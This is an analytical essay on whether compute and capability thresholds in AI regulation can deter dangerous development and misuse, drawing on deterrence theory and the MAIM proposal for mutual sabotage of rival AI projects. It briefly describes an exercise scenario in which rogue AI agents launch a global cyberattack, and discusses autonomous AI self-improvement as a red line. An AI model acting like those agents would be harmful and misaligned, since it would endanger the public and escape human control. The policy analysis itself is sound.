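# Can fixed compute and capability thresholds deter dangerous AI development and misuse?

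## What the thresholds are and what deterrence requires

A threshold in AI regulation is a cutoff that determines which AI systems or developers a rule covers. The best-known thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting the parameters, and they can count the computation this takes. A US executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold of this kind (Pistillo et al., 2025, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*). President Trump later revoked the order, but by then the European Union had included a similar threshold in its AI Act. Supporters of these thresholds worry about models that could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they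 want governments to know about such models early. Whether a threshold also deters anyone from building or misusing such models is a separate question.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Pistillo and colleagues liken training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, is the car's speed.

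For language models of the standard design, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, explain where the 6 comes from. For each token the model first makes a prediction, in a "forward pass" that costs about two operations per parameter. A "backward pass" then works out how to adjust each parameter, and costs about twice as much, so four more. Two and four make six operations per parameter per token.

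Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is slightly above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Training the same model on half the data would take 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

The formula is rough but fairly accurate. Erben and colleagues tried it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a detailed calculation. The easiest mistake is to use the wrong value for P. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and P includes only those active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at a time, needs the same 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for 20 trillion tokens as the smaller model above.

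A run's compute can also be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the run achieves. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second, and Erben and colleagues put the usual share between 20% and 60%. At 40%, ten thousand of these chips would take about 35 days to perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This method requires no knowledge of the model's design, so a regulator can use it to check the developer's own calculation. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures.

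There is less agreement on which compute to count. The EU counts all compute meant to improve the model before deployment, including compute used for generating artificial training data and for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only the main run, because research linking compute to performance measured that run and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to its compute. The second reason is weaker now, since Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after the main run.

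### Compute, capability and resource lines

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise. The US executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

A capability threshold is a defined ability, and testing establishes whether a model has it. For example, a rule might apply once tests show that a model gives a non-expert substantial help in making a biological weapon, one of the dangers the US order named. The AI Act also has a capability criterion, but it isn't fixed. It covers models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), expects that level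 to change as models improve. The Act's only fixed threshold is its compute figure, which the Commission has the power to change.

A resource threshold measures something else that a developer has or spends, such as revenue or chips. The US order also contained one of these, which required owners of computing clusters above a certain capacity to report them. Heim and Koessler note that such a threshold applies to anyone who has the hardware, whatever they do with it. It would cover a company that runs models but never trains one.

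Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute thresholds, largely for practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training begins and count it afterwards. Large training runs are planned and budgeted in advance, so the Commission expects providers to estimate compute to within 30% before the main run, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that they will exceed the threshold. By contrast, a developer can test capabilities only once a model exists and count users only after people start using it. After training, records from whoever supplied the chips can help confirm the compute figure without exposing the model's design. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. How closely compute tracks danger is disputed, and Heim and Koessler, who defend its use, call it an imperfect proxy.

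An early warning of this kind also gives the regulator little information. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run that a model will cross the threshold, but they concede that what it could report then may be of limited use for judging risk. The model does not exist yet, so the regulator learns only how big it will be.

### Triggers and caps

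A threshold can be a trigger or a cap. Developers may cross a trigger, but they take on duties when they do. A cap is a limit that nobody may cross, such as one set by a treaty banning all training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The same number could be used for either.

The thresholds in the AI Act and the US order trigger obligations but do not ban the model. A company over the EU threshold has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The US order required companies to tell the government about large training runs, report how they protected the finished model and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Pistillo and colleagues say a compute threshold should serve as "a filter and a trigger" for closer scrutiny, and Heim and Koessler argue that compute alone should generally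 not determine which safeguards a model needs.

EU procedure fits that reading, because crossing the threshold brings a model under scrutiny but may not leave its provider with lasting duties. A provider over the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, for instance because it falls well short of the most advanced models. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end.

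Any deterrent effect of a trigger comes from the duties and penalties attached to it, which influence different choices. The duties make a large model somewhat more expensive and slower to release, which could in principle lead a developer to train a smaller one. The penalties fall on a developer who crosses the threshold and then ignores the duties, for example by failing to notify. A company that trains an enormous model, reports it on time and does the required tests has complied fully, because the EU threshold triggers duties but does not prohibit large models.

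### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by convincing them that they can expect to lose more than they gain. The term comes mainly from military strategy. Mallory's *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, describes two standard forms. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as a fine for an unreported training run. Deterrence by denial makes the act so unlikely to succeed that attempting it looks pointless, for example by keeping advanced chips out of a developer's hands so that the run cannot take place. Mallory prefers denial where it is feasible, because punishment requires the deterrer to keep up the threat indefinitely.

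A simple inequality shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an actor goes ahead when

p × B > d × r × S

Here B is what the act is worth to the actor, p is the chance that it succeeds, d is the chance of detection, r is the chance that a response follows detection, and S is how much the response would hurt. All five are the actor's own estimates. Suppose B is 100, p is 0.9, S is 300, and d and r are both 0.5. The expected gain is 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 300 = 75, so the actor goes ahead. If better monitoring raises d to 0.8, the expected loss rises to 120 and the actor holds back. Denial can also deter the actor by making success less likely. If d stays at 0.5 but p falls to 0.7, the expected gain is 70, which is less than the expected loss of 75. If d or r is zero, the expected loss is zero however large S is.

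Real companies and governments do not decide by multiplying five numbers, and Mallory notes that deterrence theory now assumes only limited rationality. Deterrence by denial and deterrence by inflicting costs also overlap, as *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* observes of military cases. For example, an export control that doubles the price of a large training run without preventing it works partly by denial and partly by inflicting a cost.

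Mallory's list of what successful deterrence needs is longer, but four conditions carry over to AI thresholds.

**The target knows where the threshold is.** An actor cannot weigh a threat it has never heard of or cannot interpret. *What Deters and Why*, another RAND study (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries. It identified no failure in which the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intent. The sample is small and concerns armies, so it only modestly supports a claim about AI companies. A published compute threshold meets this condition well, but a capability threshold is less clear because a developer and a regulator can honestly disagree about whether a model has reached it.

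**Deterrence requires that someone can detect when a developer crosses a threshold.** The EU relies first on providers to report themselves. Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking a figure that a developer has declared and finding a training run that nobody declared. They doubt that regulators can verify compliance comprehensively without further legal powers or international agreements. Mallory describes how aggressors use proxies to obscure who is responsible for an act. A developer might create similar confusion by spreading a training run across several suppliers' chips.

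**The deterrer can carry out the response.** It needs the legal power and the means to respond in time. Mallory worries about the accomplished fact, where the aggressor finishes before the response starts. In AI, this happens when a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, because a later fine does not bring the copies back.

**The target believes that the response will come.** This belief, called credibility, depends heavily on reputation. A deterrer that threatens and then backs down leads others to expect the same next time, and Mallory considers that impression hard to reverse. The AI Act has little reputation for enforcement so far. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025).

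Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a precise and well-known threshold does little to deter a developer who expects never to be caught.

### Building, releasing and misusing

Lawmakers may want a threshold to prevent any of three acts: building a dangerous system, releasing it, or misusing one that already exists. Different people commit these acts, at different times and with different resources.

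The US order required companies to report large models they were developing or planning to develop, whether or not a product followed. The EU's duties fall only on a provider that places a model on the Union market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The notification can come before training ends, but only because the provider intends to market the model. On the face of that definition, a developer that trains a very large model and supplies it to nobody in the Union would not have these duties.

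A training compute threshold does not directly address misuse, because people who misuse a model usually haven't trained one. They use someone else's system, download a published model, or steal one. Pistillo and colleagues point out that answering a single request takes far less compute than a training run. A criminal who uses a finished model to plan an attack stays far below 10^25 FLOP and does not have to notify a regulator.

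The threshold can still affect such a person indirectly, through the duties it places on the developer. Misuse becomes harder if the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards that block harmful requests and protects the parameters from theft. This is deterrence by denial, carried out by the developer. Its effectiveness depends on the quality of those safeguards, which the compute figure does not set, and it covers only models whose developers are subject to the law and obey it.

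The actors a threshold might affect therefore have little in common, but the test for each is whether they would act differently because of it. A large company that sells in Europe has revenue and a reputation to lose, so it will probably report its training runs. A government training a model for its own military may regard a foreign regulator's fine as irrelevant. A smaller developer close to the threshold might trim its next run to stay under, which would change the model without necessarily making it safer. Someone with a downloaded model and a plan to hurt people may not know that the threshold exists.

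## Deterrence theory: why no single number deters everyone

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, made the best-known attempt to quantify what it takes to deter a country. He asked how many nuclear weapons would keep the Soviet Union from attacking the United States. His standard was "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a viable society.

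McNamara's numbers described a punishment, so they correspond to S, the cost of the response, in the inequality given earlier. The nearest equivalent in an AI law is the size of the fine. A compute threshold instead marks the act that triggers the punishment. Deterrence theory gives little support to a single fixed number for either the punishment or the trigger.

### McNamara's numbers

McNamara presented the standard to President Johnson on 3 December 1964, in the U.S. Defense Department's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction deterrence required, but suggested that killing about 25% of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation".

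The standard McNamara announced in 1965 was close to this. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, gives it in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) as 25 to 30% of the population and two-thirds of industry. Later in 1965, in a draft of the U.S. Defense Department's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, McNamara wrote that the United States "cannot and need not state with precision" what damage it had to threaten, but that it must have the capability whatever the cost. By January 1968 he was using 20 to 25% of the population and 50% of industry, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period.

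Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, later called the 1968 level a "judgment" by McNamara that the president and Congress accepted. Their office's calculations, summarised in the State Department note, suggest how he reached it. If 100 one-megaton warheads got through, they would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the Soviet population, and destroy 59% of industry. With 200 warheads, the figures rose to 21% and 72%. The second hundred added only 6 percentage points to the population killed and 13 to the industry destroyed, and further warheads would add less still. Since 200 delivered warheads are just enough to meet the 1968 standard, it sits at about the point where extra warheads start to add little damage.

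That curve depends on how closely Soviet people and factories clustered in cities, and it does not measure how much loss Soviet leaders would accept. It did give planners a steady number, because cities are few and do not move, a point Leitenberg (2026) makes about targeting in general.

### A ceiling for the Air Force

In an interview published by the National Security Archive, William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, called assured destruction "a white lie", a device for fending off the Air Force. The Air Force's bomber and missile command wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara kept asking Kaufmann what the upper limit was. McNamara and Enthoven then decided that bombers, land-based missiles and submarines should each have enough surviving weapons to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons. They had a chart of cities and megatons, and once it got down to towns of 25,000 people,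 another warhead would kill too few to be worth buying.

The size of the missile force had an even weaker basis. Kaufmann thought the figure of 1,000 Minutemen "came out of the hat" after haggling had brought it down from 1,400. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled in a passage Krepon quotes that McNamara chose a number Congress would find acceptably large, and could not himself have shown that it was necessary. *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966* ties the doctrine to Johnson's need to hold down military budgets while he paid for his social programmes.

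The standard was therefore largely a way to limit spending, but there was also a strategic argument for it. McNamara told Johnson in 1964 that the Soviet Union could cancel out new American defences by building more missiles, at substantially less cost than the defences. Trying to protect most of the American population would therefore start an arms race that the United States would lose because its side cost more. Planning to destroy Soviet weapons also had no natural stopping point. Kaufmann recalled a national list of more than 40,000 targets, and anyone who wanted more missiles could add targets to it.

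The threat to cities was real. The National Security Archive (2018) lists urban and industrial targets among the options in the war plan of late 1962, although General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*In the Shadow of MAD*, 2001) that "we never targeted cities". Kaufmann makes the narrower and more plausible claim that the war plan did not change when McNamara adopted the standard. McNamara's percentages set the size of the arsenal, and the planners in Omaha went on choosing the targets.

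### Tailored deterrence

Critics of assured destruction objected above all to the words "any industrialized nation". Keith Payne, an American strategist, argued in *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence and a New Direction* (2001) that Cold War theory had assumed a generic opponent who reasoned much as an American official would. Tailored deterrence requires a government to find out what a particular opponent values, what it has at stake, how much risk it tolerates, what it knows, and what alternatives it has.

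The oldest dispute was over what Soviet leaders valued. Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued in *Nuclear Strategy* (1979) that they feared losing control of their state more than they feared losing citizens. Paul Nitze, who served in McNamara's Pentagon, held a related view. According to *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter of a book about him, he thought American weapons held in reserve would deter Soviet leaders more than the risk of mass casualties. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and still come out a superpower.

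Stakes and alternatives change with the situation, even for one opponent. McNamara wrote in the later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that deterrence "must work over a range of situations". A leader at peace can stay at peace, but one who is losing a local war or expects an attack within hours may think that holding back is just as dangerous as striking.

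Fidel Castro's case illustrates how risk tolerance and information affect deterrence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to use nuclear weapons if the United States invaded Cuba, even though, he later said, he expected Cuba to be destroyed. In the early 1980s, former Soviet officials recalled, Castro again pressed Moscow to take a harder line and even raised the possibility of nuclear strikes. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, relate that he stopped after Soviet officials briefed him on what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment, although the American arsenal had not changed.

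US policy gradually moved towards tailoring deterrence to each adversary. In 1980 President Carter approved plans to threaten what Soviet leaders seemed to value most, including their political and military control. The Defense Department's 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review replaced "one size fits all" deterrence with separate approaches to rogue states, terrorist networks and rival great powers. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review set out different strategies for Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It warned North Korea's leaders that a nuclear attack would end their regime, while its strategy for Russia focused on countering the belief that a limited nuclear strike might win a war.

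### Does the exact number matter?

Bundy came to think that strategists' calculations of acceptable losses had little to do with how leaders think. In *To Cap the Volcano* (1969) he wrote that any real political leader would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities as a catastrophic blunder. He later used the term "existential deterrence" for the idea that the mere existence of usable nuclear weapons deters, whatever the plans for using them. Minimum deterrence, the policy that usually goes with this idea, calls for a small force that can survive an attack and hit back.

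Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, reached a similar conclusion. He thought that leaders could make "easy calculations of what one country can do to another" (quoted in Zatsepina, 2025, *Waltzing into uncertainty*). The Cato Institute (2013), a libertarian research group, used the history of the US nuclear arsenal to argue for a much smaller one, saying that US nuclear policy had long rested on myths "invented to manage Pentagon politics". Kaufmann's account makes that claim about US policy hard to dismiss.

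Burr and Savranskaya's material allows a partial test. It comes from a 1995 study for which BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet officers and officials. One general remembered a 1972 exercise at which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million people and destroy 85% of the country's industry. He said that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembled when asked to push a button and wanted assurance that it was definitely an exercise. A Soviet Defence Ministry study had concluded in 1968 that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. BDM's researchers thought American analysts had underestimated how thoroughly the Soviet leadership was deterred.

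This evidence supports Bundy less strongly than it seems to. Eighty million people was roughly a third of the Soviet population, well above McNamara's standard, so Brezhnev's reaction cannot show whether a tenth of that number would have frightened him as much. The Soviet Union also kept building weapons, although the doctrine had assumed that Moscow would not try to match the American arsenal because it already had enough to retaliate. The interviewees said that Soviet leaders sought superiority in long-range missiles and still did not feel secure. BDM attributed much of the buildup to the defence industry, which delivered more weapons than the armed forces asked for, though Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded.

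The same interviews give tailored deterrence mixed support. Nearly all the Soviet interviewees had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike, partly because American missile silos looked too poorly protected to be meant for retaliation. Soviet leaders kept the option of striking first if they saw an attack coming, so an American show of strength in a crisis could have provoked the attack it was meant to prevent. American planners could not have seen that risk by counting warheads. But American analysts misread the Soviet Union despite decades of expensive study, and tailoring works only as well as the deterrer understands its target. It can also justify almost any weapon, because there is always something else the opponent might value.

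Retrospective interviews from a collapsing state cannot settle the question, and every theory is consistent with the absence of nuclear war. Bundy was probably right about a deliberate, all-out nuclear attack, because the losses would have been so large that their exact size hardly mattered. The characteristics of the actor being deterred matter much more for lesser acts and smaller penalties, which are what AI law deals with.

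### Red lines and how they erode

A red line is a declared limit that is meant to bring a response if crossed. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that opponents who cannot negotiate freely tend to settle on limits that each expects the other to notice, such as a river or an old border. "No poison gas" is a more stable rule than "a little poison gas", because zero stands out and any other amount is open to argument. Round numbers also stand out, so a car salesman who works out his lowest price as $2,507.63 can expect the customer to ask for $7.63 off.

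By this test, 10^25 FLOP is a fair choice of number, but it is a less compelling limit than a river or zero because models don't change abruptly at that point. Everyone can see where the line is, but also that it could have been drawn elsewhere.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling described how an opponent can get past a fixed limit through small violations. His example was a child told not to go in the water, who sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single step seems worth a punishment. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and the only available response to a violation is a trade embargo that would hurt both sides. A state that exceeds the cap by 10% can reasonably expect the others to tolerate it. If they do, and each later run is 10% larger than the one before, the tenth run uses about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP without any single step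 having been clearly worth an embargo.

In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman studied how states make gains against an opponent without crossing the line that would start a war. He found that they exploit four weaknesses in such lines. A line may be arbitrary, so that going slightly past it seems trivial. It may be imprecise, so that states can dispute whether anyone has crossed it. Violations may be hard to verify. And a line may be incomplete, so that an opponent can reach the forbidden goal by a route the line does not cover. Both sides made moves of this kind in the Berlin blockade of 1948. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to West Berlin without attacking anyone, and the Western powers flew supplies over the blockade, which left Moscow to choose between shooting down transport planes and letting them through.

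A compute threshold is precise but arbitrary. It is also incomplete if developers can gain dangerous capabilities without a large training run, and it is hard to verify when a developer has not declared its run. A capability threshold such as "substantial help in making a biological weapon" is not arbitrary, because it describes something people fear, but it is imprecise. Switching from one kind of threshold to the other gives a determined developer a different weakness to exploit.

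Strategists also disagree about whether a line should be clear. RAND's study of American commitments since 1945, described earlier, supports drawing clear lines. But an opponent can infer from a clear line what it can do safely. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, described an American defence perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June. Historians doubt that the speech caused the invasion, but critics have cited it ever since as a warning.

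Clear lines also commit the side that draws them. In 2012, President Obama said the use of chemical weapons in Syria would be a red line. After a large sarin attack in August 2013, he did not order a strike and instead accepted a deal under which Syria gave up its declared stockpile. His critics say the episode damaged American credibility, while his defenders say the threat of force eliminated more chemical weapons than bombing would have. A vaguer warning would have spared him the choice of whether to strike, but it might also have persuaded Syria's government that he was not serious.

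Legislators have less freedom than diplomats to be vague. A legal threshold has to be fairly clear, because a court will not readily uphold a fine for crossing a line the law never defined. Regulators can still make inspections unpredictable. Firms would then know what the law requires but not when anyone will check, which avoids encouraging them to go right up to the limit of what inspectors can detect.

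### How large a penalty must be

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard way to size a penalty in a 1968 article on crime and punishment. An act is deterred when

d × F > G

where d is the probability that the offender is caught and punished, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the act. Dividing both sides by d gives the smallest penalty that works, G/d. This is the earlier inequality in a simpler form, with the chances of detection and response combined and the gain treated as certain.

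Three hypothetical actors show what this means for fines on AI developers. The first is a firm that sells mainly in the regulator's own market. It gains $200 million by evading a duty, perhaps by skipping safety tests and launching a product months early, and it is caught half the time. To deter it, the fine must exceed $200 million / 0.5 = $400 million. If the regulator also takes back the $200 million gain, an additional fine of just over $200 million is enough, because the firm still loses just over $400 million when caught.

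A firm abroad has the same $200 million to gain, but the regulator catches it only one time in twenty. The fine must now exceed $200 million / 0.05 = $4 billion, ten times as much. The firm may not have $4 billion. If the regulator can reach only $1 billion of the firm's assets, the expected loss is $50 million, and the firm goes ahead however large a fine the law allows. Only better detection helps, and with $1 billion at risk, the chance of being caught has to rise above 20%.

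Finally, a fine cannot deter a state that believes a rival's more advanced AI system would threaten its survival. Such a state values continuing its own project more than any sum of money, and no foreign regulator could collect the fine anyway. Other governments would have to stop the project from succeeding or threaten something the state values more than money. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposes deterring such projects with the threat of sabotage.

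No single fine suits all three. A fine slightly above $400 million deters the domestic firm, but it costs the foreign firm only about $20 million on average against a gain of $200 million, and it has no effect on the state. A fine above $4 billion would deter both firms if they could pay it. But the domestic firm would then face an expected loss of more than $2 billion, over ten times its potential gain, and if the duty were at all unclear, it might abandon lawful work to avoid the risk of a violation.

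Becker's condition assumes that offenders know the odds of punishment and care only about the average outcome. Becker himself noted that people with experience of the courts generally thought a higher chance of punishment deterred more than a harsher punishment. Whether firms behave this way is an empirical question, and real AI laws cap fines. The arithmetic still shows why a regulator with a small budget for investigations cannot keep compensating with larger penalties.

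### What carries over to AI

Existential deterrence applies poorly to AI developers, as Becker's condition shows. If the loss is a million times the gain, even a one-in-100,000 chance of suffering it outweighs the gain by ten to one, so a leader facing nuclear retaliation can badly misjudge the odds and still hold back. But a fine of twice the gain stops working once the chance of paying it falls below one half. For AI developers, the exact size of the penalty and the exact chance of detection therefore both matter, and both vary between developers.

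McNamara's planners also had a more stable target to measure than AI regulators do. Soviet cities stayed in place, while improving algorithmic efficiency lets developers get more capability from the same compute every year. A training run is also harder to detect than a nuclear attack, because from outside it looks much like any other work in a data centre. And a regulator may face dozens of companies and several governments, whereas McNamara had one main opponent.

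Regulators have one advantage over nuclear strategists, which is that they can carry out their threats repeatedly. Each modest fine makes the next threat more believable, whereas a nuclear power cannot carry out its threat now and then to show that it is serious. Repeated fines work inside a legal system, where the regulator can compel evidence and seize assets.

A fixed number can also be useful even if it deters no one. McNamara's Defense Department used his assured-destruction percentages to decide when to stop buying missiles, whether or not those percentages described what Brezhnev feared. Regulators can likewise use a compute threshold to decide which companies to look at first.

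The tailored deterrence theorists' warning applies fully between states, because governments do not even agree on what deterrence is. Zatsepina describes Russia's "strategic deterrence" as a continuous effort, in peace and war, to influence opponents by military and non-military means. A government that thinks this way might treat a foreign limit on training compute as an opponent's attempt to influence it, and respond accordingly.

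## Strategic argument: can states deter each other's AI projects?

The best-known proposal for deterring a state that foreign fines can't restrain is the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. It argues that if a state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds, and that expecting this should deter the state from trying.

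MAIM contains no compute threshold, but some of its critics prefer a treaty that would ban training runs above a fixed number of FLOP. Both plans have to restrain a state that expects to win the AI race.

### The case for mutual sabotage

The argument starts with a rival's fears. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and China is not. If the Americans lose control of the system, it endangers everyone, including China. If they keep control, they could use it to speed up all military research and perhaps find a way to neutralise China's nuclear forces, for instance by locating its submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues call this second outcome a "strategic monopoly". Since both outcomes threaten China, it has reason to want the project stopped even if it doesn't know which one will happen.

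China must also be able to detect the project in time, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it could, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres and AI companies guard their information poorly. Shutting out the best foreign intelligence services could take years, and the companies would lose many of their staff, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies.

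The threat is an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think the physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, because this would take three to five times as long as building a normal data centre and leave the project exposed during construction.

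Governments are supposed to show restraint without a treaty once they recognise their situation. Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, because a state threatens to stop a project before it is finished rather than to retaliate after an attack. In the inequality given earlier, p × B > d × r × S, nuclear deterrence makes S, the harm done by the response, enormous. MAIM is deterrence by denial, since it mainly pushes p, the project's chance of success, towards zero.

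To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build data centres away from cities, let rivals inspect them, and make the escalation ladder clear so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend that states agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff is meant to be temporary, giving states time to work out verification, after which they might develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision.

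### What would cross the line

The main red line in MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They say policy should also watch for highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology capabilities, and they reject "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as too vague to serve as a red line.

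This is a capability threshold, and partly a rule about conduct, because a state could own AI systems able to run a recursion without running one. Hendrycks and colleagues regard compute as the most robust tracker of AI capability, but they use it for a different purpose, to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states.

Governments could base MAIM on a compute threshold, for example by announcing that they will sabotage any training run above 10^27 FLOP. This would be easier to state than a ban on recursion, but it would not closely match what rivals fear. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the danger to China comes from the gap between American and Chinese capabilities, and that no particular level of AI marks the moment of defeat. Two states that both train at 10^27 FLOP might be evenly matched, while a state that uses a tenth of that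 compute with much better algorithms might be ahead of both.

### Can a rival tell when the line is crossed?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, published one of the most systematic critiques. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that the red line is the weakest part. By the time a state deploys AI systems capable of a recursion, its rivals have almost no time left to respond. An earlier line also has problems. A model built to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model's abilities can grow after training as people build better tools around it.

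The change is also gradual, because AI systems take over research work bit by bit. A state could therefore approach full automation without clearly crossing the line on any one day. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The problem resembles Schelling's example of a child wading into the water, but a rival state, unlike the child's parent, cannot see how far the other has gone.

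Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that recursion is a specific activity and that, under most projections, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. In their view, rivals can start with a vague line and clarify it through talks.

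The point about ambiguity is correct, but the power grid is a poor comparison because everyone knows when a grid goes down. With recursion, a foreign government would have to work out whether AI systems do 60% or 90% of the research in another country's laboratory. A threat that is vague about the response can work if the act is obvious, but it works much less well when it is unclear whether the act has happened. The threat might still discourage a government from openly launching a fully automated research programme, but it would do little to prevent a gradual shift towards one.

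MIRI also objects that the argument for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. But a state that cannot see whether a rival has crossed the line cannot credibly threaten to act when it does, so it needs the inspections before it has the leverage to demand them. It could instead threaten something else the rival values, which MIRI likens to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, which is true but doesn't make MAIM work.

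Espionage might solve this circular problem, because spying doesn't require permission. But the arrangement would then depend on AI companies remaining easy to spy on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), another MIRI paper, describes the narrow range of security this requires, strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere. A company could upset this balance by improving its security for ordinary commercial reasons.

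### Knowing who did it

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks, or may lack, each of them. One is attribution. A country under nuclear attack knows who fired, but an AI-assisted attacker could imitate another country's methods, and the victim might never find out who was responsible.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that this applies the wrong standard. They argue that sabotage stops a project no matter who carries it out, so MAIM doesn't require retaliation or attribution.

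That answers the objection as far as denial goes. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to warn a state that it has gone too far, which is hard to do covertly because the state has to know who is warning it. The original paper even counts it as an advantage that some covert sabotage would leave few signs. A government whose training run fails for no clear reason may blame its own engineers or the wrong country, and either way it doesn't learn where its rival's limit is.

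A RAND Corporation exercise suggests that officials would put a high priority on identifying an attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to work out who was responsible before they could shape an international response. Although the attackers in that scenario were AI agents rather than a state, a government whose data centres had just failed would also need to know who was responsible.

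### Delay and denial

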